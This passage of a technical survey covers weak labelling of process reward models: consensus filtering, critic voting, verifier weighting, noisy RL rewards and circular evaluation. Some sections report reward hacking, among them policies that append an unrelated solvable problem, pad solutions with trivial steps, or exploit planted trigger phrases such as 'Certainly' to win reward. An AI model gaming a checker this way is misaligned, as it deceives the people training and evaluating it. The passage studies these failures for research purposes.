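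### The arithmetic of agreement

One way to catch a critic's mistakes is to get a second label from another source and keep only the examples on which the two agree. This works less well when the labellers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two labellers judge whether solutions contain an error, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the solutions. If they share a weakness, both could be wrong on 12%, even though each is still wrong only 20% of the time.

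| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Items kept | 68% | 84% |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 5.9% | 14.3% |

Filtering by agreement reduces the error rate from 20% to 5.9% when the labellers' errors are independent, but only to 14.3% when they overlap. Labellers with overlapping errors also agree more often. A high agreement rate can therefore mean either that both labellers are accurate or that they make the same errors, and checking which is true requires a sample of trusted labels.

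First-error labels have more than two possible values, which should make agreement more informative. An eight-step solution has nine possible labels (−1 and 0 to 7), of which eight are wrong. If two labellers err independently and spread their errors evenly over those eight, they agree on a wrong label for only 0.5% of items, and 0.8% of the kept labels are wrong. Real errors aren't spread evenly, though. A subtle mistake may lead both labellers to return −1, and an unusual but valid step may lead both to flag it. The more their errors concentrate on the same labels, the closer the result comes to the binary case.

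Difficulty alone can also make errors overlap. Suppose half the items are easy, with each labeller wrong on 5%, and half are hard, with each wrong on 35%. The average error rate is still 20%, and the errors are independent within each half. Filtering keeps 90.5% of the easy items but only 54.5% of the hard ones, so the hard share falls from a half to 38%. Among the hard items that remain, 22.5% have wrong labels, compared with 0.3% of the easy ones. Overall, 8.6% of the kept labels are wrong, compared with 5.9% if the error rate were 20% on every item.

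### Consensus filtering with rollouts and a critic

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of filter to 860,000 solutions. They labelled each one with rollouts and again with the critic, and kept the roughly 40% for which both methods gave the same position for the first error.

A solution has only one first error, so whenever the two methods disagree, at least one of them is wrong. They disagree on about 60% of the solutions, so their error rates before filtering must add up to at least that much.

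A PRM trained on all the rollout labels reached an average localisation F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, and one trained on all the critic's labels reached 46.5. The PRM trained on the filtered set did about as well as the critic version with 40% of the examples. This saved training time but not labelling work, because the team first had to label all 860,000 solutions both ways, with eight rollouts per step. For someone who already has the critic's labels, this comparison gives little reason to add rollouts.

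The filter also handles solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step poorly. Rollouts often succeed from such a step, so the rollout label tends to be −1 (no error). When it is, the filter discards the solution if the critic finds the error, and keeps it with a wrong label if the critic misses it. The filter can also discard sound solutions to very hard problems, where rollouts often fail.

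Even so, the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released after consensus filtering scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench, above the 61.2 of the critic that had helped to label their training data. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps, they located 56.0% and 64.5% of the errors, while a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K located 28.2%. The models had apparently learned to recognise a kind of error that the filter tends to remove. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 13 PRMs, the larger model still had the highest ProcessBench score, and a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model also came first overall in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

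It is less clear how much of this success came from filtering. In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million rollout-labelled examples down to 1.5 million, which improved the resulting PRMs. Hard and soft rollout labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, perhaps because soft labels still gave many correct steps scores below 1. However, these tests compared filtered rollout labels with unfiltered ones, not with the critic's labels alone. The critic and the rollout models also both came from the Qwen2.5 family, so their errors may overlap more than those of unrelated models.

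### Asking one critic sixteen times

Rahman and colleagues label each step as correct or incorrect by majority vote over a model's repeated checks, without rollouts or reference answers. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check every solution 16 times. For each solution, they randomly picked one written check whose verdicts matched the vote on every step and used it as the training example. This left about 63,000 examples.

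Voting on steps can give a different result from voting on whole solutions. Suppose one of a critic's three checks flags only step 2, another flags only step 3, and the third flags nothing. A majority vote on the whole solution would reject it, because two checks found an error. But a majority vote on each step would label the solution error-free, because no step was flagged by more than one check. Step voting therefore finds an error only when most of the checks flag the same step.

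A 14-billion-parameter PRM reached a localisation F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench when trained on step-voted labels, compared with 63.9 when trained on labels from a single check. Voting on the overall verdict gave 66.6, and having the critic review and revise its own check gave 65.8. With a smaller critic, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, step voting raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. Since the critic stayed the same within each comparison, the improvement came from the extra checks and not from a more capable labeller.

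Rahman and colleagues checked the labels directly by annotating 75 solutions (788 steps) themselves, without seeing the automatic labels. Their annotations matched the step-voted labels on 89% of the steps and the labels from a single check on 76%. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how well a PRM learned from the labels. However, the sample is small, the annotators designed the method, and it is easier to agree on individual steps than on the exact first error.

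The two percentages also give a rough idea of how independent the 16 checks were. If each check were right on any given step with probability 0.76, independently of the others, a majority of 16 would be right about 99% of the time, but the observed figure was 89%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from annotators' mistakes, but much of it probably comes from steps that the critic repeatedly misjudges, and more checks by the same critic can't correct those errors.

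### Showing the critic the right answer

Rahman and colleagues also tested giving the critic a reference answer, which can reveal that a solution's final answer is wrong and that the solution therefore contains an error. The resulting PRM scored 66.4, slightly below the 67.5 from step voting without the reference answer.

They attribute the difference to anchoring, in which seeing the answer biases the critic's judgement of the steps towards the final outcome. It may accept a flawed step when the final answer is right, or reject a sound step when the answer is wrong. In the logic problem from the previous section, C does follow from the premises, but step 1 derives it from the wrong one. A critic given C as the right answer might accept the step anyway. In the cosine solution, the reference answer is 152 and the solution's answer is 28. A critic given both might reject step 1 even though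 it is correct.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. It seems to compare 16 checks without the answer to one check with it, so both the number of checks and the information given to the critic changed. A single check without the answer scored 63.9 F1, so giving the critic the answer improved the labels by 2.5 points. Voting over 16 checks with the answer would show whether the answer helps or hurts when the number of checks is the same.

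The results for the four parts of ProcessBench don't clearly support anchoring either. If anchoring were the main cause, step voting should have its largest lead on Omni-MATH, where solutions with right answers most often contain wrong steps, and its smallest on the grade-school problems, where they rarely do. The lead was 1.6 points on Omni-MATH and 1.8 on the grade-school problems, and smaller on the other two parts. Differences this small could be due to chance. The 788-step check compared only voting with a single check, so it doesn't show whether anchoring is the main cause.

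Anchoring would be a particular problem for consensus filtering because rollout labels already depend on the final answer. If the critic's labels also depended on it, both methods would be more likely to miss the same wrong steps in solutions with right answers, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

For other tasks, a critic may need the reference. *ExComm* (2026) uses a critic to find errors made by tool-using AI agents on benchmarks such as GAIA, where a solution may depend on the results of a web search. A critic can recalculate 1.0175²⁰, but it can't tell from the text alone whether an agent reported a web page accurately. *ExComm* therefore gives the critic a full reference solution, including the intermediate results, because a final answer alone isn't enough to check each step.

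### Weighting unequal verifiers

A majority vote gives every vote the same weight. This makes sense for repeated checks by one critic, but when the votes come from different models, some can be much more accurate than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes *Weaver*, a system that judges whole answers rather than steps. It combines 33 models that score or judge answers and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

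Weaver first turns each model's score into a yes or no vote and drops the least useful models. It then estimates the probability that an answer is right, given the votes s₁, …, sₘ:

P(right | s₁, …, sₘ) = P(right) × P(s₁ | right) × … × P(sₘ | right) / P(s₁, …, sₘ)

Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the models' votes are independent, given whether the answer is right.

In an invented example, models A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and right and wrong answers are equally common. Each vote has a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the model's accuracy, which gives 2.20 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.85 for C. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, a simple majority rejects it by two votes to one. The weighted vote also rejects it, but only by 2.23 to 2.20.

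The accuracies are usually unknown, but Weaver can estimate them from how often the models agree. If a model is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and errors are independent, the agreement rate g between models i and j satisfies

2gᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

In the example, A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%, calculated without any labelled answers. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem. It allows accuracy to differ between right and wrong answers, and it uses labels for 1% of the test questions to estimate how common right answers are.

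This calculation gives wrong accuracies when models make the same mistakes. If A and B shared enough mistakes to agree on 80% of the answers instead of 74%, with everything else unchanged, the formula would estimate accuracies of 95% for A, 84% for B and 68% for C. A and B would gain weight because of their shared mistakes, and C, whose errors are independent of theirs, would lose it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge by having it choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. It chose a right answer 87.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer, without any verifier, gave 72.2%, and a simple average of ten highly ranked scoring models gave 69.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. The gains shrank as the team added more verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples.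 These results count only final answers, so a right answer with a wrong step is a success. They do not show whether the same weighting would improve first-error labels.

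## When are weak labels good enough for training?

Labels that help a PRM pick right answers may not help it find wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on rollout labels, critic labels and human labels. The PRMs' ranking at picking right answers was the reverse of their ranking at finding wrong steps.

### One comparison, two orders

The rollout labels and the critic labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, so any difference between the PRMs trained on them comes from the labels. The human labels came from PRM800K, which covers about 12,000 problems, all from the MATH dataset. Zhang and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with their test data, which left 264,000.

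They tested each PRM in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, another model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM picked the one with the highest product of step scores. A pick counted as a success if its final answer was right. The second test was first-error localisation on ProcessBench, scored against expert labels.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 | Localisation F1 | F1 on grade-school problems | F1 on Omni-MATH |
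|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Critic | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The best-of-8 results are close to a tie, while the localisation gap is 16 points. Two-thirds of the one-point best-of-8 gap between rollout and human labels comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where the PRM trained on rollout labels picked 13 more right answers out of 272 than the one trained on human labels. On the other six benchmarks, the average gap is 0.4 points. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a PRM, scored 66.2, which is better than all three PRMs.

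Some of those 16 points may come from PRM800K's different problems and solutions rather than from who made its labels. But PRM800K had less than a third as many examples, none from olympiad datasets, and still gave the best results on olympiad problems. By one estimate, about 20% of its labels are wrong. If that is right, its advantage doesn't depend on perfect labels.

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and poorly on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM located 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the critic-trained PRM located 24.7% and passed 97.1%. This would be expected if rollouts often recover from wrong steps and often fail after correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before labelling a step correct, both test results got worse.

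### Why best-of-8 hides the difference

A rollout label records whether a step can lead to the right answer, and best-of-8 counts right answers. Neither penalises a wrong step that still leads to the right answer, so PRMs can differ greatly in how well they find such steps and still get similar best-of-8 scores. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public rollout labels located 3.8% of the errors on average, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located 38.2%. Their best-of-8 scores were 64.3 and 64.9.

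A better error-finder can do worse at best-of-8 when every solution with a right answer contains a wrong step. All eight solutions then look flawed to a perfect step checker, and a PRM that overlooks harmless mistakes has an advantage. This should happen more often on hard problems, where more of the right answers come from flawed solutions. If one of the eight is completely sound, a perfect step checker will choose it and get the right answer.

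Zhang and colleagues also found that four openly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When step scores are multiplied together, the lowest has the most influence on the product. Selection by these PRMs therefore depended largely on the answer, although they were meant to score the whole argument. The lowest score fell on the final step much less often for the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released after consensus filtering.

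The rule for combining step scores also matters. A rollout-trained PRM estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, so multiplying its scores makes little sense. In an invented example, solution X has step scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and solution Y has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Y ranks higher by product (0.18 against 0.108), but the last scores give X an estimated 90% chance of being right and Y 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on critic or human labels.

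### How a noisy reward can preserve the ranking

Best-of-8 uses a PRM's scores once. In reinforcement learning, a model called the *policy* writes solutions, gets a reward for each one, and learns to write solutions that get higher rewards. Labelling errors can therefore affect what the policy learns to write.

As the first section explained, random checking errors still leave right solutions with a higher average reward than wrong ones. Let R be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker accepts any wrong solution with probability p and rejects any right one with probability q, whatever else the solution contains, the average of its verdict R̃ is

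E[R̃ | R] = p + (1 − p − q)R

If a policy is right on a share s of problems, its average reward is p + (1 − p − q)s. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, a policy that is right 60% of the time averages 0.46, and one that is right 70% of the time averages 0.52. Both averages are wrong, but the better policy still gets the higher one. The constant p usually cancels out in training, because common methods compare each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem.

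Checker errors weaken the training signal. When 1 − p − q is 0.6, as in the first section's example, detecting a difference takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many checked solutions as with perfect labels. The signal vanishes when p + q reaches 1, and above 1 the checker rewards wrong solutions more than right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the whole course of training and finds the same boundary. Noise mainly changes the speed of learning while p + q is below 1, but wrong ways of reasoning take over once it exceeds 1.

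Experiments partly support the 1 − p − q formula. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, even though 1 − p − q was still 0.4. The formula gives the average reward but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will train stably. In another study they cite, a checker whose errors were mostly false acceptances gave slightly worse results than one whose errors were mostly false rejections, at the same value of 1 − p − q.

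### When errors depend on the solution

The formula holds only if p and q are the same for every solution. A hypothetical checker would violate this condition if it normally accepted 80% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, but accepted 95% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones when they contained a certain phrase.

If 1% of the policy's solutions contain the phrase, an audit would find that the checker accepts about 80% of right solutions and 6% of wrong ones, which looks fine. But a wrong solution with the phrase has a 90% chance of a reward, compared with 80% for a right solution without it. Once the policy has learned to use the phrase every time, being right raises the chance of a reward by just 5 percentage points. The checker's average error rates have changed, even though the checker itself hasn't, because the policy now writes different solutions.

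*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* expresses this problem as a covariance between the checker's scores and features that training can make more common, measured among solutions that are equally right or equally wrong. If the checker's errors are random, the covariance is zero and the simple formula holds. If it isn't zero, training also pushes the model towards those features.

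The same paper tests errors that depend on format. The checker wrongly accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. The policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though 1 − p − q is well above zero for both groups of formats, which would predict an improvement. Format dependence may not be the main cause, because two corrections that assume constant error rates raised accuracy to 31.2% and 31.9%. Those corrections also normalised the rewards differently, so the uncorrected training set-up may have handled noise poorly.

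In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Gupta and Joshi provide cleaner evidence from experiments with planted triggers. They report that rewarding wrong answers that contained "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that accepted wrong answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. The outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

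PRMs have weaknesses of this kind even when no one plants them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward the policy had gained from a PRM. In another, using a PRM's score as the reward for the whole solution reduced accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%.

Models do not always learn to exploit systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. These false acceptances did not increase during training, and accuracy on separate tests stayed within a margin fixed in advance. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. An average can therefore look harmless even when wrong programs are repeatedly rewarded on a small group of tasks.

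### How much does a cheap verifier lose?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran a large practical test of weak rewards in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response, and a language model judged which criteria the response met. They trained with different models as the judge, and three frontier models scored the results.

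Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, came within 1.0 point of the best judge on average and delivered 95% of the available improvement. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. A rule that picked the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy did worse, losing 2.7 points on average and delivering only 46% of the available improvement on the full medical test.

A judge's agreement with the frontier models was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally, with an F1 (here the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but Qwen3 8B got worse when trained with itself as the judge. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a model may more easily find the blind spots of a judge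 identical to itself.

The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Frontier models scored the policies, so if they share a bias with the cheap judges, a policy that learned to exploit that bias would look better than it is. Two human experts reviewed 50 verdicts from one of the frontier models and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The verdicts also covered a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy's responses change during training. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitable biases or run controlled repeats with different random seeds. They do show that paying much more for a judge may bring very little benefit, at least when other models do the scoring.

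### A PRM as the reward

Rahman and colleagues tested a PRM reward against the reference answers to six mathematics benchmarks, which are a firmer standard. They trained the PRMs on critic labels chosen by a vote on each step, without using reference answers. One version gives its verdict on each step directly, and the other writes an explanation before each verdict. In the main comparison, the reward was the PRM's yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

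| Reward | Accuracy, one solution per problem | Accuracy, average of 16 solutions | PRM's localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | 43.9 | 41.4 | – |
| PRM, verdicts only | 44.1 | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| PRM with explanations | 47.4 | 45.2 | 65.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 34.5 with one solution per problem. Training with the explaining PRM as the reward beat training with the final-answer check by about 3.5 points. The lead remains when scores are averaged over 16 solutions, which matters because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The PRM without explanations was no better than the answer check as a reward, even though it located errors slightly better than the explaining PRM. A small difference in localisation F1 is evidently a poor guide to which PRM will make the better reward.

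The weak label may have beaten the reference answer for two reasons. The answer check rewards a lucky solution as much as a sound one. The PRM was also trained on the judgements of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the 7-billion-parameter policy, so some of the larger model's mathematical knowledge may have reached the policy through the reward. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't show whether the policy's reasoning also became sounder.

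These gains depended on preventing the policy from exploiting the PRM. Without format restrictions, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps the reward had reached its maximum, and accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer and no text after it.

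Rewarding individual steps created other loopholes. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps marked correct. A solution with two bad steps out of five gets 0.6 on that part. Adding 15 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.9. The policy learned to pad its solutions this way, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

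Step verdicts could still help when used more selectively. The best version rewarded only the steps marked correct in accepted solutions and penalised only those marked incorrect in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0 on three benchmarks, against 41.1 for the whole-solution verdict. This version also led to padding unless the researchers added a penalty on steps.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a solution for matching the most common answer among 16 attempts. This worked about as well as the answer check for 150 training steps and then collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting had worked well for making the PRM's training labels, where the solutions were already written and training couldn't change them to match the vote.

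### Mixing a few human labels with many answer labels

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines human step labels with cheap labels for final answers. Its PRM, RSP, predicts two probabilities for every step: that the step breaks a valid solution (bₜ), and that it repairs a broken one (rₜ). The probability gₜ that the solution is valid after step t is

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ

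The cosine solution from the first section has a false identity at step 2. Suppose RSP gives that step a break probability of 0.8 and the other steps 0.05, with a repair probability of 0.1 throughout. The probability that the solution is valid starts at 1 before step 0, and is 0.95, 0.91, 0.19 and 0.26 after steps 0 to 3. It first falls below 0.5 at step 2, so RSP reports step 2.

A human label trains the value at its own step, while a final-answer label trains only the last value. Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, a final-answer label also affects what the PRM learns about earlier steps. RSP used a fifth of PRM800K and three answer-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one. The paper compares RSP with other PRMs trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

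| Training labels | Best-of-N | Localisation F1 | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 69.1 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Final-answer labels copied to every step | 73.9 | 37.6 | 62.9 |
| Human labels and pseudo-labels | 66.1 | 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Human and final-answer labels, without propagation | 73.6 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Human and final-answer labels, RSP | 74.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

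The first two rows show the reversal again. Human labels were 19 points better for locating errors but this time nearly five points worse for best-of-N answer selection. They also produced the worst policy, which scored slightly below its 59.2 from before training. Reinforcement learning with a final-answer check alone reached 63.0. The runs with a PRM consulted it only when every sampled solution to a problem had failed the answer check, so they test it in a limited role.

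The pseudo-labels were the PRM's own predictions on unlabelled steps, used whenever it was at least 90% confident that a step was right or wrong. With an F1 of 2.1, the PRM had become almost useless for localisation. Self-labelling had been on from the start of training, when a confident prediction may mean nothing. Xie and colleagues also replaced labels with a PRM's predictions, but only after training it on filtered rollout labels, and their F1 rose. So the failure is a reason to be careful about when to use a PRM's own labels, but it doesn't prove that they never work.

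Human labels look less essential in a further experiment, where RSP scored 58.3 on localisation with human labels alone and 56.2 with final-answer labels alone. However, the makers of the final-answer dataset had used a large reward model to keep only high-confidence examples, which probably removed many solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps. Jia and colleagues also got good localisation from whole-solution labels when the labels reflected the reasoning and not just the answer.

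### Good enough for what?

Weak labels are good enough for ranking answers if the resulting PRM beats a majority vote on new problems with reliable reference answers. The three PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison did not beat the vote, but their later PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered labels, scored 67.6 and 69.3 against the vote's 66.2. Ranking may not require step labels at all. A 72-billion-parameter model that gives each solution a single score reached 68.9, almost as good as the PRM of the same size, though its localisation F1 was only 38.9.

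Rewarding a policy is more demanding, because training can teach the policy to exploit the checker's mistakes. Correct solutions must keep receiving higher rewards than wrong ones on the policy's current output, including any style or format it has recently adopted. An audit before training can't establish that. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, using a trusted checker every ten training steps prevented learning from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. It is safer to keep the answer check as the main reward and use the PRM only when every solution fails, which avoided the exploitation seen when the PRM supplied the whole reward.

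Rollout labels are adequate for locating errors on grade-school problems but poor on olympiad ones. Harder problems need labels from a person or model that examines the steps. Rahman and colleagues' critic-trained PRM and Zhang and colleagues' consensus-filtered one located errors better than the PRM trained on the human-labelled PRM800K, although Rahman and colleagues used a larger base model and Zhang and colleagues used more data. Where some human labels exist, RSP's results suggest adding answer labels to them instead of using only one kind. In every case, the evidence that the labels were good enough came from ProcessBench's expert labels, since a best-of-N test would have ranked some of the worst error-finders near the top.

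## What goes wrong when training and test labels come from the same process?

*Circular evaluation* means testing a system against labels from the process that supplied its training labels, or from a similar one. A model can then score higher by repeating the labeller's mistakes than by avoiding them. ProcessBench could expose bad training labels because experts made its test labels. If Zhang and colleagues had tested their PRMs on rollout labels instead, the PRM trained on rollout labels would probably have come first. Its small lead at best-of-8 suggests this, since that test and the rollout labels both depend on final answers.

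### Routes from training to test

Training data can contaminate a test in at least five ways:

- The same problems appear in both sets, so the model may remember an answer or a method.
- The same solutions appear in both sets, so the model may remember the label.
- The same labeller marks both sets.
- Related labellers mark the two sets. They might be two models from one family, or a model and another one trained on its outputs.
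- The same scoring prompt supplies the training reward and the test score, even if the reference labels come from somewhere else.

Removing duplicate problems fixes the first route and most of the second, but not a shared labeller, a related labeller or a shared prompt, because these affect new problems in the same way as old ones. Suppose a faulty script marks every first error one step too late in both the training and the test set. A model that has learned to name the step after the error will score 100 on the test, even if all the test problems are new. A model that always finds the true error will have a localisation F1 of 0, because its answers will not match the labels on any flawed solution.

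*ReCast* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong, splits its data carefully but still leaves this kind of overlap. It groups 6,257 failed runs by source benchmark, question and reference answer, and assigns whole groups to either training or testing, so no question appears in both. But all the runs come from *Who&When Pro*, a dataset made by inserting an error into each of a set of successful runs to make it fail. The labels are reliable about where each error was inserted. However, if inserted errors have a recognisable style, a model can learn to look for that style, which will work just as well on the test set but may not work on errors that agents make by themselves.

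### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each solution gets one of two labels, "correct" or "flawed". The model is wrong on a share e of the solutions, the labeller on a share w, and both on a share c. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on 1 − e − w + c of the solutions (c is added back because subtracting e and w removes the shared errors twice), and both are wrong on c. The measured score is therefore

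agreement = 1 − e − w + 2c

The table uses a labeller that is wrong 20% of the time. Models A and B are invented.

| | Model's errors (e) | Shared errors (c) | Score against the labels | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Copy of the labeller | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Model A | 18% | 12% | 86% | 82% |
| Model B | 12% | 3% | 74% | 88% |

Model A could be trained on the labeller's output and model B on labels from elsewhere. B is 6 points better than A but scores 12 points lower on the test.

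True accuracy is 1 − e, so the measured score is off by 2c − w. It is too high if the model shares more than half of the labeller's mistakes, and too low if it shares fewer. When the errors are independent, c = ew, and the score is too low for any model that is right more than half the time. Such a model can score too high only if it shares more of the labeller's mistakes than it would by chance.

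Models can share that many mistakes without one being trained on the other's labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, the models were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their mistakes were independent. With e and w both at 8%, c is about 4.9%, which is 62% of the labeller's mistakes. One of these models, scored against another's labels, would get about 94%, although its true accuracy is 92%. A perfect judge would get 92% and rank below it. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

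Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, observed a similar distortion when they treated one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the truth and scored other models against them. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Writing style can't explain this, because the judge only compared the options chosen. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

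### When the label is a step number

Two labellers can both be wrong about a first error and still disagree, because they name different steps. Let q be the share of their joint errors on which they give the same wrong label. The measured score is then

agreement = 1 − e − w + (1 + q)c

For binary labels, q = 1. Kim and colleagues measured q for multiple-choice answers. On questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

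If step labels behaved like that second set, a model would have to share more than 1/1.42, or about 70%, of the labeller's mistakes before its score became too high. Step numbers therefore offer some protection against accidental overlap. Training on the labeller's output can remove that protection, because the model can learn which wrong step the labeller tends to choose, which raises both c and q.

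Labelling errors also distort localisation F1, because the labels determine which solutions count as flawed. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions are flawed, and the labeller's only mistake is to return −1 for 10 of the flawed ones. The test set then has 40 solutions labelled flawed and 60 labelled correct. A perfect model locates all 40 labelled errors, but the errors it finds in the 10 mislabelled solutions count as false alarms. It therefore passes only 50 of the 60 and gets an F1 of 90.9, while a copy of the labeller scores 100. Against the true labels, the copy would locate 80% of the errors and pass every correct solution, for an F1 of 88.9.

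### Search systems scored by their own judge

The clearest demonstration comes from information retrieval. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Human assessors and *Umbrela*, a tool that prompts a language model, had both judged how relevant the retrieved passages were. The systems' scores are in NDCG, a measure that rewards putting relevant passages near the top and has a maximum of 1.

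Umbrela worked well for the 60 best systems, few of which used a model judge internally. It disagreed with the human assessors about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.84 (the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered differently).

Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades, to simulate developers building the judge into their systems. This improved the results according to the human assessments, so developers could sensibly do it. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95, which suggests they had almost nothing left to improve. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 against the human assessments. The share of system pairs that Umbrela and the human assessments ranked differently rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau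 was 0.44, which means they ranked about 28% of pairs differently.

This is an extreme case, because the systems used the same grades that later scored them. A trained model would only partly reproduce its labeller's judgements. Re-sorting also makes the systems more alike and therefore harder to rank, so circularity may not explain all of the extra disagreement. The gap of more than 0.2 between the two sets of scores is harder to attribute to other causes. One system in the original, unsimulated data also contained a model judge. It scored 0.81 under Umbrela and 0.63 under the human assessments.

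### Preference leakage

In the TREC simulation, the judge was part of the system. A judge's preferences can also reach a system through its training data. Researchers already knew that language models tend to score their own text more highly, which is called *self-preference*. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

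In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate "student" on each set of answers, starting from the same base model. They used base models without instruction tuning because that tuning might already have included text from one of the three. All three original models then judged the students against each other on two sets of open-ended questions.

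Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let AVG(i, j) be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for models i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

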